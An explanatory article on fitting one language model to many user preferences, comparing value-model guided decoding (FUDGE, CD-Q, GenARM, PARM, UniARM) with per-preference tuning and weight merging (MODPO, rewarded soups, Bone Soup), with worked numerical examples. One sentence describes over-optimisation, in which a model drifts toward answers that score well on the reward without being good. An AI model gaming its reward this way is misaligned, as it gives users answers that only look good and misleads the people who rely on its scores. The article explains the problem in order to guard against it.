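# Steering a Language Model with a Value Model or Adapting the Model to Each Preference

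## What are the two ways to fit one language model to many preferences?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train one model and offer it to everyone, but people want different things from it. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares two users. A PhD student with an academic question probably wants a factual and informative reply, while safety and humour matter more for a five-year-old looking for a virtual playmate. Serving both is hard because good qualities often conflict. *Bone Soups* (2025) gives an example from question answering, where a complete answer is likely to include something irrelevant and a strictly relevant one may leave something out. Better training may improve both qualities for a while, but eventually someone has to choose a compromise, and different users would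 choose differently.

There are two main ways to give each user a different compromise. Both use a base model, the language model whose word probabilities are the starting point. In guided decoding, the developer keeps the base model fixed and adds a second network, a value model, which scores possible continuations as the text is generated and so shifts the choice of words. The alternative is to change the base model itself, so that each preference gets its own version.

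### From logits to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Logits can be negative and don't have to add up to a fixed total. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

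*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, presents a toy customer-service model with only four possible next tokens. Their logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which total 19.13, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

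Software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy model escalates about one case in five. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax step. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first option's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

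We can also change a model's output from outside by adjusting its logits. Adding 1 to the logit for the clarifying question raises its exponential from 2.72 to 7.39, and the four probabilities become 0.512, 0.162, 0.311 and 0.015. The model now asks for clarification more than twice as often, without any retraining. Adding 1 to all four logits would leave the probabilities the same, since they depend only on the differences between the logits.

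### Reward models and the KL penalty

To fit a model to a preference, someone has to measure how well an answer satisfies it. The usual tool is a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a finished answer and returns a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the picked answers tend to score higher. The recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

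P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. Only the difference between scores affects this chance, so the zero point is arbitrary and a helpfulness score of 2 means little by itself.

The score is also only a proxy for what people like, and sometimes a rough one. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures helpfulness with a reward model built on GPT-2, a small and old language model. This reward model picks the answer that people preferred in about 73% of test comparisons. For humour, the paper uses a small classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text. A high humour reward therefore means that an answer resembles a joke, but the user may not find it funny.

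Reward models score finished answers, but guided decoding requires scores for unfinished ones. The value model provides these scores by predicting the expected reward of the completed answer.

Rewards also drive retraining, through reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights (the learned numbers inside the network) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If this runs unchecked, the model drifts towards answers that score well without being good, a problem known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

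average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over texts that the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become than it was under the starting model. In the four-token example, adding 1 to the logit for the clarifying question produces a KL divergence of about 0.09, compared with 0 when the logits are unchanged. The penalty is heaviest when the tuned model puts a lot of probability on text that was very improbable before. The KL penalty β sets how much the divergence counts against reward, so a large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model, while a small β lets it move far to gain reward.

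### One user, two approaches

Suppose a user wants answers that are 70% helpful and 30% humorous. Preference weights, written μ, express this as a list of numbers that sum to one, here μ = (0.7, 0.3). They turn two rewards into one:

0.7 × helpfulness reward + 0.3 × humour reward

Suppose a plain answer scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for humour, and a jokier one scores 1.4 and 1.5. For this user, who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and humour at 0.3, the plain answer wins by 1.55 to 1.43. For a user who weights them equally, the jokier answer wins by 1.45 to 1.25. However, the weights reflect a user's priorities only if the two rewards have comparable scales. If the humour model's scores were ten times larger, humour would dominate the total even with a weight of 0.3.

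With guided decoding, the developer trains one value model for helpfulness and one for humour. When the user asks a question, the base model computes probabilities for the next token, the value models score the candidate tokens, and the software mixes the two scores 70 to 30. It then multiplies the mixed score by the guidance strength γ and adds the result to the base model's log-probabilities, much as the toy example added 1 to a logit. For another user, the software uses the same base model with a different mixture.

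The most direct way to build a preference-specific base model is to run reinforcement learning on the combined 70/30 reward and then generate text from the model in the ordinary way. The drawback, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, is that every new preference needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. Model merging is a variant that takes less training. The developer trains one model for helpfulness and one for humour, then averages their weights, in the simplest case 70 to 30.

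Lee and colleagues prefer a third approach. They write the preference into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a single model to follow such instructions across the whole range of preference weights. This needs neither a value model nor a separate model for each user, but it still relies on retraining, and the one retrained model has to cover every preference. Xie and colleagues include an earlier prompt-based method among their baselines.

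### Measuring a whole range of compromises

A method that serves many preferences has to be tested at many settings of the preference weights. *MATO* (2026) lowers the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and gives the remainder to humour; *Bone Soups* uses steps of 0.1. At each setting, the researchers generate answers to test prompts and average each reward. They then plot each setting as a point on a chart, with helpfulness on one axis and humour on the other.

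One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one of them. The Pareto front is the set of points that nothing dominates, so that on the front no objective can improve without another getting worse. Here is a small example with invented rewards:

| Preference weights (helpful, humorous) | Helpfulness reward | Humour reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.0 | 4 | 1 |
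| 0.7, 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0, 1.0 | 1 | 4 |

The point (2, 2) is off the front, because (3, 3) beats it on both objectives. The other three points make up the front.

Hypervolume condenses the front into one number. Rectangles are drawn to each result from a reference point that is worse than all the results, say (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the total area they cover, counting overlaps once. Between helpfulness 0 and 1 the covered region is 4 units high, between 1 and 3 it is 3 units high, and between 3 and 4 it is 1 unit high, so the total area is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. The point (2, 2) adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside that of (3, 3). With three objectives, the area becomes a volume. A larger hypervolume means that the results score higher, spread more widely, or both. The value also depends heavily on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), the same front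 has a hypervolume of 20. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same reward models and reference point.

Hypervolume doesn't depend on which user received which result, but the controllability score does. In Xie and colleagues' definition, a pair of settings succeeds only if all the rewards are ordered as the preference weights require. The setting with more weight on helpfulness must earn more helpfulness reward, and likewise for humour. Four settings make six pairs, and five of them succeed, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. The middle pair fails because going from 0.7/0.3 to 0.3/0.7 should raise the humour reward but lowers it from 3 to 2. Steps of 0.1 give eleven settings and 55 pairs, so a score of 0.982 in a published table means that one pair failed.

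*One Model for All* (2026) uses a related statistic, Kendall's τ, which is calculated separately for each objective. When there are no ties, it equals the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example it is 1 for helpfulness and 0.67 for humour. Both statistics depend only on the order of the rewards, so a method whose rewards move in the right direction by just a hundredth of a point at each step still gets the highest possible score.

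### Why average reward cannot settle the matter

Comparing methods by their average reward is simpler but can mislead, as four hypothetical methods show. The first is the example above. Each list of results is ordered from the user who wants only helpfulness to the user who wants only humour.

| Method | Results (helpfulness, humour) | Average reward | Hypervolume | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
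| Wide range | (4, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2), (1, 4) | 2.50 | 11.00 | 0.83 |
| Same for everyone | (2.5, 2.5) four times | 2.50 | 6.25 | 0.00 |
| Wide range, reversed | (1, 4), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 1) | 2.50 | 11.00 | 0.00 |
| Narrow range | (1.3, 1.0), (1.2, 1.1), (1.1, 1.2), (1.0, 1.3) | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

Average reward does not distinguish between the first three methods, although one ignores the users and another gives them the opposite of what they asked for. Hypervolume does not detect the reversal. Controllability is highest for the method whose answers are worst on average.

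A fairer average multiplies each reward by the user's own preference weights. Xie and colleagues also report this measure, calling it the inner product. The reversed method does score worse on it, averaging 1.75 against 3.25 for the wide range. But a method that gave every user (3.25, 3.25) would also average 3.25 while offering no control, and the user who cares only about helpfulness would get 3.25 instead of 4.

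Weighted sums can also miss a balanced compromise that some users might well want. Suppose the only available results were (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2.2, 2.2). Neither of the first two dominates the third, so it belongs to the Pareto front. But no preference weights would select it, because its weighted reward is always 2.2, while one of the other two always earns at least 2.5.

Even a full chart of rewards doesn't show the resources needed to produce it. The comparison between guided decoding and preference-specific base models therefore covers three points. The first is which outputs each approach can produce, given that guided decoding has to start from a fixed model's probabilities and retraining can change them. The second is how much training, memory and extra computation per token each approach needs. The third is how fast each can serve a new preference. A new preference may be a change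 in weights, such as from 70/30 to 50/50, on objectives the developer has already prepared for, or it may be a new objective, such as brevity, for which nobody has yet trained a value model or a tuned model. Fu and colleagues treat the ability to add an objective as a separate property, extensibility, because a method can adjust to new preference weights at once and still need retraining for a new objective.

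## How does a value model steer a fixed model?

At every step of guided decoding, the software takes the base model's probability for each candidate token, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the value model's score, and rescales the results so that they again sum to one:

P_new(token | text) ∝ P_base(token | text) × exp(γ × V(text + token))

Here "text" is the prompt plus everything written so far, and "text + token" is that text with one candidate token added. P_base is the base model's probability for that token. V is the value model's score, which estimates the reward the finished answer will earn if that token comes next. The guidance strength γ sets how much the score counts, and at γ = 0 the base model writes as usual. The ∝ stands for the final rescaling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P_base + γ × V.

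Take the customer-service model again, and suppose that a value model for customer satisfaction has scored its four options:

| Next token | Base probability | Value | New probability, γ = 1 | New probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.637 | 0.4 | 0.554 | 0.420 |
| Escalate | 0.202 | 0.3 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.142 | 1.2 | 0.275 | 0.464 |
| Deny the request | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

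With greedy decoding, guidance at γ = 1 doesn't change the choice at this step, because looking up the order is still the most probable option. At γ = 2, the clarifying question becomes the most probable. Only the differences between the values matter, as with logits.

An early version of the formula came from probability theory and had no rewards in it. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a given attribute, such as formality, and started from Bayes' rule:

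P(token | text, attribute) ∝ P(token | text) × P(attribute | text + token)

A small classifier estimates the last factor, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. This is the guided decoding formula with γ = 1 and the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the value. Yang and Klein noticed that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would adjust the strength of the control, but they didn't do it because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) allowed any numerical reward in place of the attribute and made the strength adjustable. They derived the formula by finding the best tradeoff at each token between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model.

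### Why unfinished text needs its own score

The reward arrives only at the end. In Mudgal and colleagues' set-up every token earns zero until the marker that closes the answer, and at that point the whole answer receives its reward. Twenty tokens into a 200-token answer, the rewards therefore contain nothing that could separate a good next token from a bad one. The value fills the gap:

V(text) = average final reward of the answers that the base model would write from here

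If the base model completes an opening with an answer worth 2 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, the opening's value is the average, 1.1. This average assumes that the base model writes the rest unaided, so it leaves out the effect of guidance on later tokens.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to steer a fixed model with an ordinary reward model. The first, ARGS, applies the reward model directly to unfinished text. This takes little compute, but the reward model has learned only from complete answers, so its scores for fragments are unreliable. ARGS often drifted into gibberish as its answers grew longer, and on one benchmark Xu and colleagues had to cut its reward coefficient from 1.5 to 0.4 to stop this. The second, Transfer-Q, writes out a continuation for each candidate token and scores that. It took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, against about 8 for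 ARGS, even though it simulated only 20 further tokens per candidate. A value model learns during training to predict the final score from unfinished text, so it doesn't need to write out these continuations.

Yang and Klein give an example of the resulting foresight. Their system had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear" by writing a second line of exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables it could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" landed on the tenth syllable.

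### Training an explicit value model

The simplest recipe is a regression. The base model answers a large set of prompts, and a reward model scores each finished answer. Every answer then supplies many training examples, one for each prefix (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on), all with the same target. If an answer earned 1.7, the value model should predict 1.7 from each of its prefixes. Training minimises

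½ × the sum over prefixes of (V(prefix) − final reward)²

These targets are noisy, since a promising opening can end badly by chance, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. If the same opening leads once to a reward of 3 and once to a reward of 1, the best prediction is 2, as the definition of value requires. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions and if the base model wrote the answers, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss that would use the true values. They call the method CD-FUDGE because Yang and Klein had trained their classifiers in the same way, with a yes-or-no label in place of the reward. For the couplets, Yang and Klein drew 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium.

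The outcome of a single answer is a noisy target, especially for early prefixes, where most of the answer is still open. Temporal-difference learning uses the value model's own predictions to reduce the noise. In Mudgal and colleagues' version, CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the average of the current predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For the customer-service text above, that gives

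0.637 × 0.4 + 0.202 × 0.3 + 0.142 × 1.2 + 0.019 × 0.1 = 0.49

The training target is the actual reward only when the answer is finished. Over many updates, information about rewards spreads backwards from the ends of answers to their beginnings. CD-Q can also learn from answers that the base model did not write, but it needs the base model's probabilities throughout training.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, blend the two kinds of target, using a setting between 0 and 1 to control the mixture. At 1 the target is the final reward, as in the regression, and at 0 it depends on the prediction one step ahead. They mostly chose 0.95, and a setting of 0 did slightly worse in a summarisation test.

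Values are easier to estimate when the base model is fixed, because the true values stay the same. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, also trains a value estimator, but it updates the language model at the same time. The true values therefore keep changing, and the estimator's errors affect the next update of the language model.

Han and colleagues got higher-reward answers when they guided the model with a more accurate value model. When they increased the value model's training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the reward of the guided answers rose from 0.29 to 0.41. They measured the error by generating ten completions for each partial answer and comparing their average reward with the value model's prediction. Some objectives are harder to predict than others. Xie and colleagues found that value models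 for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour reached a validation accuracy of about 80% within a few thousand training steps, while the one for the faithfulness of summaries took much longer and fluctuated more.

### Scoring the candidates

A value model that returns one number per text has to run once for every candidate token. This is impractical with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the software scores only the *k* most probable tokens under the base model. Yang and Klein use the top 200. Han and colleagues used 20 in a summarisation comparison and only five when they steered GPT-3.5, which they could access only through OpenAI's API.

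Yang and Klein drop the tokens outside the shortlist, while Han and colleagues keep them and assign each one the average value of the shortlisted tokens. Without this step, the unscored tokens would have a factor of exp(0) = 1, which could help or hurt them depending on the arbitrary zero point of the reward. If typical values were around 3, for example, the shortlisted tokens would gain a factor of about 20 over the rest. In Han and colleagues' tests, removing the step made the results considerably worse.

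The alternative is a value model that reads the text so far and scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass. Xie and colleagues build theirs this way to save time. At each position, training compares the final reward with the score of the token that actually came next and does not directly correct the scores of the other tokens.

Han and colleagues tried the same design and found that it scored rare tokens poorly. These tokens seldom appear in the training answers, so their scores stay close to arbitrary, and because the scores are exponentiated, one bad score can lead to a bad choice. In the customer-service example, a mistaken value of 4 for denying the request would raise its probability at γ = 1 from 0.019 to 0.38, making it the most likely option. Restricting the single-pass model to a shortlist of tokens improved its results a lot. The shortlist's exact size mattered little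 up to about 2,000 tokens, but performance fell beyond that. Splitting each score into a value for the text and an adjustment for the token that starts at zero also helped, because a rare token then gets roughly the value of the text it follows. The model that scores one candidate at a time still did best.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless got good results with the single pass, so the problem evidently doesn't prevent the method from working. A shortlist is an easy precaution either way, because ignoring the scores of improbable tokens after a single pass takes almost no extra computation.

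### Choosing chunks instead of tokens

A value model can also rank longer pieces of text. In Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise method, the base model writes *K* alternative continuations of *M* tokens each, the value model scores the text with each continuation attached, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The process repeats from the extended text until the chosen continuation ends the answer. In their illustration, both *K* and *M* are 4.

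This method has no γ. A larger *K* serves the same purpose, since the best of sixteen chunks will usually score higher than the best of four. When a chunk is as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-*K* sampling, in which the base model writes *K* complete answers and a reward model picks one. Shorter chunks make better use of the samples, because the software drops a poor continuation after only *M* tokens. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-*K* with up to ten times fewer samples. The user also sees the first words after *M* tokens instead of waiting for *K* full answers.

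*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a beam search over chunks, which keeps several partial answers at once. In one configuration, the software extends each of the four best partial answers in four ways by five tokens, then keeps the best four of the sixteen results. An answer whose opening ranked second at first can therefore still be chosen in the end.

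### Implicit value models

A developer who has already tuned a model for an objective can read values off it without training a value model. Tuning, as described earlier, maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, here called the reference. The ideal solution has the same form as guided decoding, with 1/β in the place of γ:

P_tuned(token | text) = P_ref(token | text) × exp((V\*(text + token) − V\*(text)) / β)

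Dividing by P_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β × log(P_tuned / P_ref) = V\*(text + token) − V\*(text)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the log-ratio ranks the candidates in the same order as V\*. If we add up the log-ratios over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the value of the prompt. V\* differs slightly from the V of the previous sections. V\* is the expected reward when the ideally tuned model writes the rest, minus the KL penalty it incurs in doing so, whereas an explicit value model averages the reward over the base model's own completions.

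Putting the log-ratio into the guided decoding formula gives

P_new(token | text) ∝ P_base(token | text) × (P_tuned / P_ref)^γ

If tuning has doubled a token's probability, guidance doubles its weight at γ = 1 and quadruples it at γ = 2. When the base model is itself the reference and γ is 1, P_ref cancels and the result is the tuned model. An implicit value model is therefore useful when γ is not 1, when there are several objectives, or when the base model is not the reference. As an example of the last case, Liu and colleagues tune a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and use its log-ratios to steer related models with up to 1.5 billion. The models must share a vocabulary so that their probabilities can be combined token by token.

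Xie and colleagues argue that an explicit value model gives better guidance than an implicit one when an objective is hard to optimise. The explicit model is trained by ordinary regression on a stable target, while an implicit one inherits every fault of the tuned model it is derived from. When they tuned a model for humour, its KL divergence kept exceeding the permitted limit, so they had to stop training early, and the half-trained model's log-ratios were noisy. Explicit guidance did clearly better than implicit guidance on the trade-off between helpfulness and humour, about as well on helpfulness and harmlessness, and slightly worse on the summary task.

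Liu and colleagues report nearly the opposite for single tokens. When they steered a model towards positive film reviews, implicit values raised the reward notably at the token level, while explicit values hardly changed it. Explicit values were better for ranking chunks, so their method uses an implicit value model to adjust each token and an explicit one to choose between chunks.

Tuning quality helps explain why these findings differ. Liu and colleagues used artificial preference data generated from a known reward, which makes tuning easier, whereas tuning failed for Xie and colleagues' humour model. The size of the differences probably matters too. One token rarely changes the expected final reward by much, and a regression on noisy final rewards can easily miss small differences that add up over a chunk. The log-ratio instead compares next tokens directly. An implicit value model therefore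 looks like a good choice for token-level guidance if a well-tuned model already exists, but a poor one if the tuning went badly.

### Reward models that score every token

Xu and colleagues' GenARM trains a network for token-level guidance directly on human preferences. Its autoregressive reward model has the architecture of a language model and assigns a probability, P_r, to every possible next token. The reward of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

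r(answer) = the sum over its tokens of log P_r(token | text before it)

Training uses the same pairs of answers as an ordinary reward model, and nearly the same formula. Each answer's total is the sum of its token scores, multiplied by a scaling constant, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answer in each pair tends to have the higher total. The data contain no labels for single tokens, so the network has to learn from these totals which tokens account for the preference. After training on harmlessness, it gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in an answer about dealing with people who disagree, and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel" in a nastier answer to the same question.

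For guidance, log P_r takes the place of the value:

P_new(token | text) ∝ P_base(token | text) × P_r(token | text)^γ

One pass through each network scores the whole vocabulary. The formula resembles the one for implicit value models but does not divide by a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on pairs of answers, includes a reference model in its training formula, which ties the result to that model. GenARM trains its reward model without a base model, so the reward model can guide any base model that shares its vocabulary, including a much larger one.

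Does forcing a reward to be a sum of log-probabilities rule some rewards out? Xu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. For any reward r, one can define

P_r(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / the sum of exp(r) over all possible answers

The logarithm of this probability differs from r only by a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt, which affects neither preferences nor guidance. However, the proof concerns complete answers. GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, which generally doesn't produce quite the same distribution as rescaling once over all complete answers.

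### Combining several objectives

With one explicit value model per objective, the software weights their scores by the user's preference weights:

P_new(token | text) ∝ P_base(token | text) × exp(γ × (μ₁V₁ + μ₂V₂ + …))

This works because a value is an average, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For the user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% humour, we therefore get the same result if we mix the two rewards before or after averaging over the possible answers. Han and colleagues rely on this to combine separately trained value models for three qualities of a summary. The value models must all average over completions from the same base model. Yang and Klein's method requires a different condition. For the couplets, they add their classifiers' log-probabilities of the right metre, the right rhyme and a sentence ending, which is correct if the three are independent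 given the text so far.

Unlike explicit values, implicit values can mislead when they are added together, because each V\* is calculated as if a model tuned for that objective alone will write the rest. Suppose that after a certain token, the reference model is equally likely to write a helpful answer, with rewards of (2, 0) for helpfulness and humour, or a funny one, with rewards of (0, 2). For a user who weights the two objectives equally, either answer is worth 1, and the average of the explicit values is also 1. But with β = 1, V\* is about 1.43 for each objective, since the helpfulness model would favour the first answer and the humour model the second. Their weighted sum is therefore also 1.43, which is more than either answer is worth to this user. Another token that always led to rewards of (1.2, 1.2) would suit the user better but rank lower.

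GenARM multiplies the probabilities from one reward model per objective, each raised to the power γ × μᵢ, and it can go wrong in a similar way. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that because these reward models are trained separately, their combined guidance may not match the balance the user wanted. Each objective also adds another network to run at every token. PARM replaces them with one autoregressive reward model that takes the preference weights as an input.

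The difficulty is to let two or three numbers control a network with billions of weights. Lin and colleagues start from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap tuning method that keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM places a small square matrix W between them:

adapted weights = original weights + s × B × W(μ) × A

where s is a scaling constant. One block of W is the same for everyone and holds what the objectives have in common. A simple linear layer computes the other block from the preference weights. In the experiments each block was only 4 × 4, so a change of preference means recomputing sixteen numbers for each adapted matrix.

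At each training step, the software draws random preference weights, builds the corresponding reward model, and computes a loss for each objective based on how well the model predicts the preferred answers. It adds up these losses, weighted by the same preference weights, and updates the shared matrices. The network is therefore trained on trade-offs between objectives, whereas GenARM combines objectives only when a user asks a question. Generation uses GenARM's formula with a single reward model.

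Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, keep the single reward model but change how the preference enters. They argue that PARM still learns separate features for each objective, and that these can become entangled with one another and with the shared ones. In UniARM all objectives use the same features, and the preference only rescales and shifts them:

new features = (1 + scale) × shared features + shift

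UniARM computes the scale and the shift by turning a short description of each objective into a vector, blending the vectors according to the preference weights, and passing the blend through small trained matrices. When both are near zero, the shared features pass through unchanged, which keeps early training stable. Besides the separate preferences for each objective, an extra term in the loss trains the network to predict which of two answers has the higher weighted total, so it learns directly from the comparison that matters to a user with those weights.

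## How is a base model built for each preference?

A developer can produce a model whose own probabilities already suit the preference, instead of steering a fixed model. The direct method is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on the user's weighted reward with the usual KL penalty.

### One training run per preference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, pursue the same goal without reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) to several objectives. As with implicit value models, β times the log-ratio for a complete answer gives its reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, which leaves

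β × difference in log-ratios = μ₁ × difference in r₁ + μ₂ × difference in r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two objectives. Information about r₁ comes from people's choices between the answers, and r₂ comes from a reward model trained beforehand. Tuning adjusts the language model until the differences in r₁ implied by this equation fit those choices.

In the earlier example, the plain answer scores 0.6 higher than the jokier one on helpfulness and 1.0 lower on humour. For a user who wants 70% helpfulness, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.12. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning for this user multiplies the odds of the plain answer over the jokier one by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Tuning for helpfulness alone would multiply them by e^6, or about 400.

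In Zhou and colleagues' tests, MODPO did at least as well as multi-objective RLHF while using under a third of the GPU time per model. It also beat averaging the weights of two DPO-tuned models, which takes less compute. But MODPO still needs a training run for every setting of the preference weights, and the tests covered only six settings in one task and four in the other.

A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. A user whose preference falls between grid points has to accept the nearest model, which may be a poor fit. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning that a minor change in preference can significantly change the best solution, so the grid has to be fine. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes steering a fixed model's internal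 activations instead, describes retraining methods of this kind as often expensive and potentially unstable.

### Averaging the weights

Rame and colleagues' answer is to train one model per objective, all from the same starting model, and average their weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the full lists of weights in the two tuned models, the merged model is

θ = λ₁ × θ₁ + λ₂ × θ₂

The merging coefficients λ sum to one. The simplest choice is λ = μ. For the 70/30 user, a weight that is 0.20 in the helpfulness model and 0.60 in the humour model then becomes 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32. Alternatively, the developer can try several values of λ on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest reward for this user. Either way, two training runs are enough for every preference between the two objectives, and the merged model is no larger than the original.

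It's surprising that averaging weights works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a network has two hidden units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs, which gives the absolute value of *x*. Swapping the two units gives a second network that computes the same function. But if we average the two networks' weights, each unit receives (*x* − *x*)/2 = 0, so the output is always zero.

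Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when such averages fail. They trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error of weighted averages of the copies' weights. When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error rose to that of random guessing in all but the smallest network. The averages worked about as well as the copies themselves when the copies split later, after at least about 3% of training for one small network and 20% for a much larger one. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays roughly flat along the straight line between their weights.

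Training networks from separate random starts can cause the mismatch in the tiny example. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) describes earlier evidence that independently trained networks can lie in the same low-error region once we reorder their neurons to match. Language models tuned from one pretrained model rarely need this reordering, because they share nearly all their training history and tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. For small changes, the outputs vary almost linearly with the weights, so averaging the models' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs.

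For several rewards, Rame and colleagues use a stricter condition. On each reward, the merged model must score at least the weighted average of the tuned models' scores. If the helpfulness model scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on humour, and the humour model scores 1 on helpfulness and 4 on humour, an equal merge must score at least 2.5 on both. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for tasks that included news summaries, film reviews and assistant replies. The merged models met the condition, even when they doubled the length of training for the news summaries. The merged models also performed about as well as models trained directly on the weighted reward, a better result for averaging than Zhou and colleagues obtained with DPO.

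Conflict between the objectives probably limits averaging. Rame and colleagues expect it to work less well when the rewards are fully opposed, since training then pulls the models further apart. They saw signs of this in image generation, where results got worse after they included a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. Starting from the same model doesn't guarantee that averaging will work either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on language classification tasks, copies of one pretrained model can end up in a few separate low-error regions. Developers should therefore test merged models at intermediate settings, which can perform poorly even when the models being merged perform well.

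### Why averaging can miss the best compromise

Even when the models connect well, their average may not be the best model for the user. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has only two weights, *x* and *y*, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Training on r₁ alone gives (1, 1), and training on r₂ alone gives (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, averaging these two models gives (2, 0), which scores −3.5, but the optimum is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6. The factor of 4 makes r₂ much more sensitive to *y* than r₁ is, so the best compromise on *y* is closer to the value that maximizes r₂.

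Better merging coefficients recover most but not all of the loss. Every weighted average of the two models lies on the straight line between (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the optimum is off that line. The best point on the line gives the first model a weight of 29% and the second 71%, and scores about −2.86.

Xie and colleagues instead train both models on mixtures of the rewards. A 60/40 mixture leads to (1.8, −0.45) and a 40/60 mixture to (2.2, −0.71). Their average is about (2, −0.58), which scores −2.601, almost the same as the optimum. As the preference changes, the optimum moves along a curve from (1, 1) to (3, −1). Both models lie on the middle part of that curve, so the straight line between them stays close to it.

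### Bone Soup, step by step

*Bone Soups* applies this idea in a method called Bone Soup, which uses mixed rewards to train one "backbone model" for each objective.

First, the developer chooses a dominant weight *b* between 0.5 and 1. Each backbone reward gives weight *b* to one objective and splits the rest equally among the others. With three objectives and *b* = 0.6, the first backbone trains on a reward that weights the first objective 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

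These mixtures form the columns of a matrix B. For two objectives it is

| | Backbone 1 | Backbone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on r₁ | b | 1 − b |
| Weight on r₂ | 1 − b | b |

The developer then trains each backbone by reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty.

When a user arrives with preference weights μ, the software looks for merging coefficients that reproduce those weights from the backbone mixtures. It solves Bλ = μ, so λ = B⁻¹μ. With two objectives,

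λ₁ = (μ₁ + b − 1) / (2b − 1), and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

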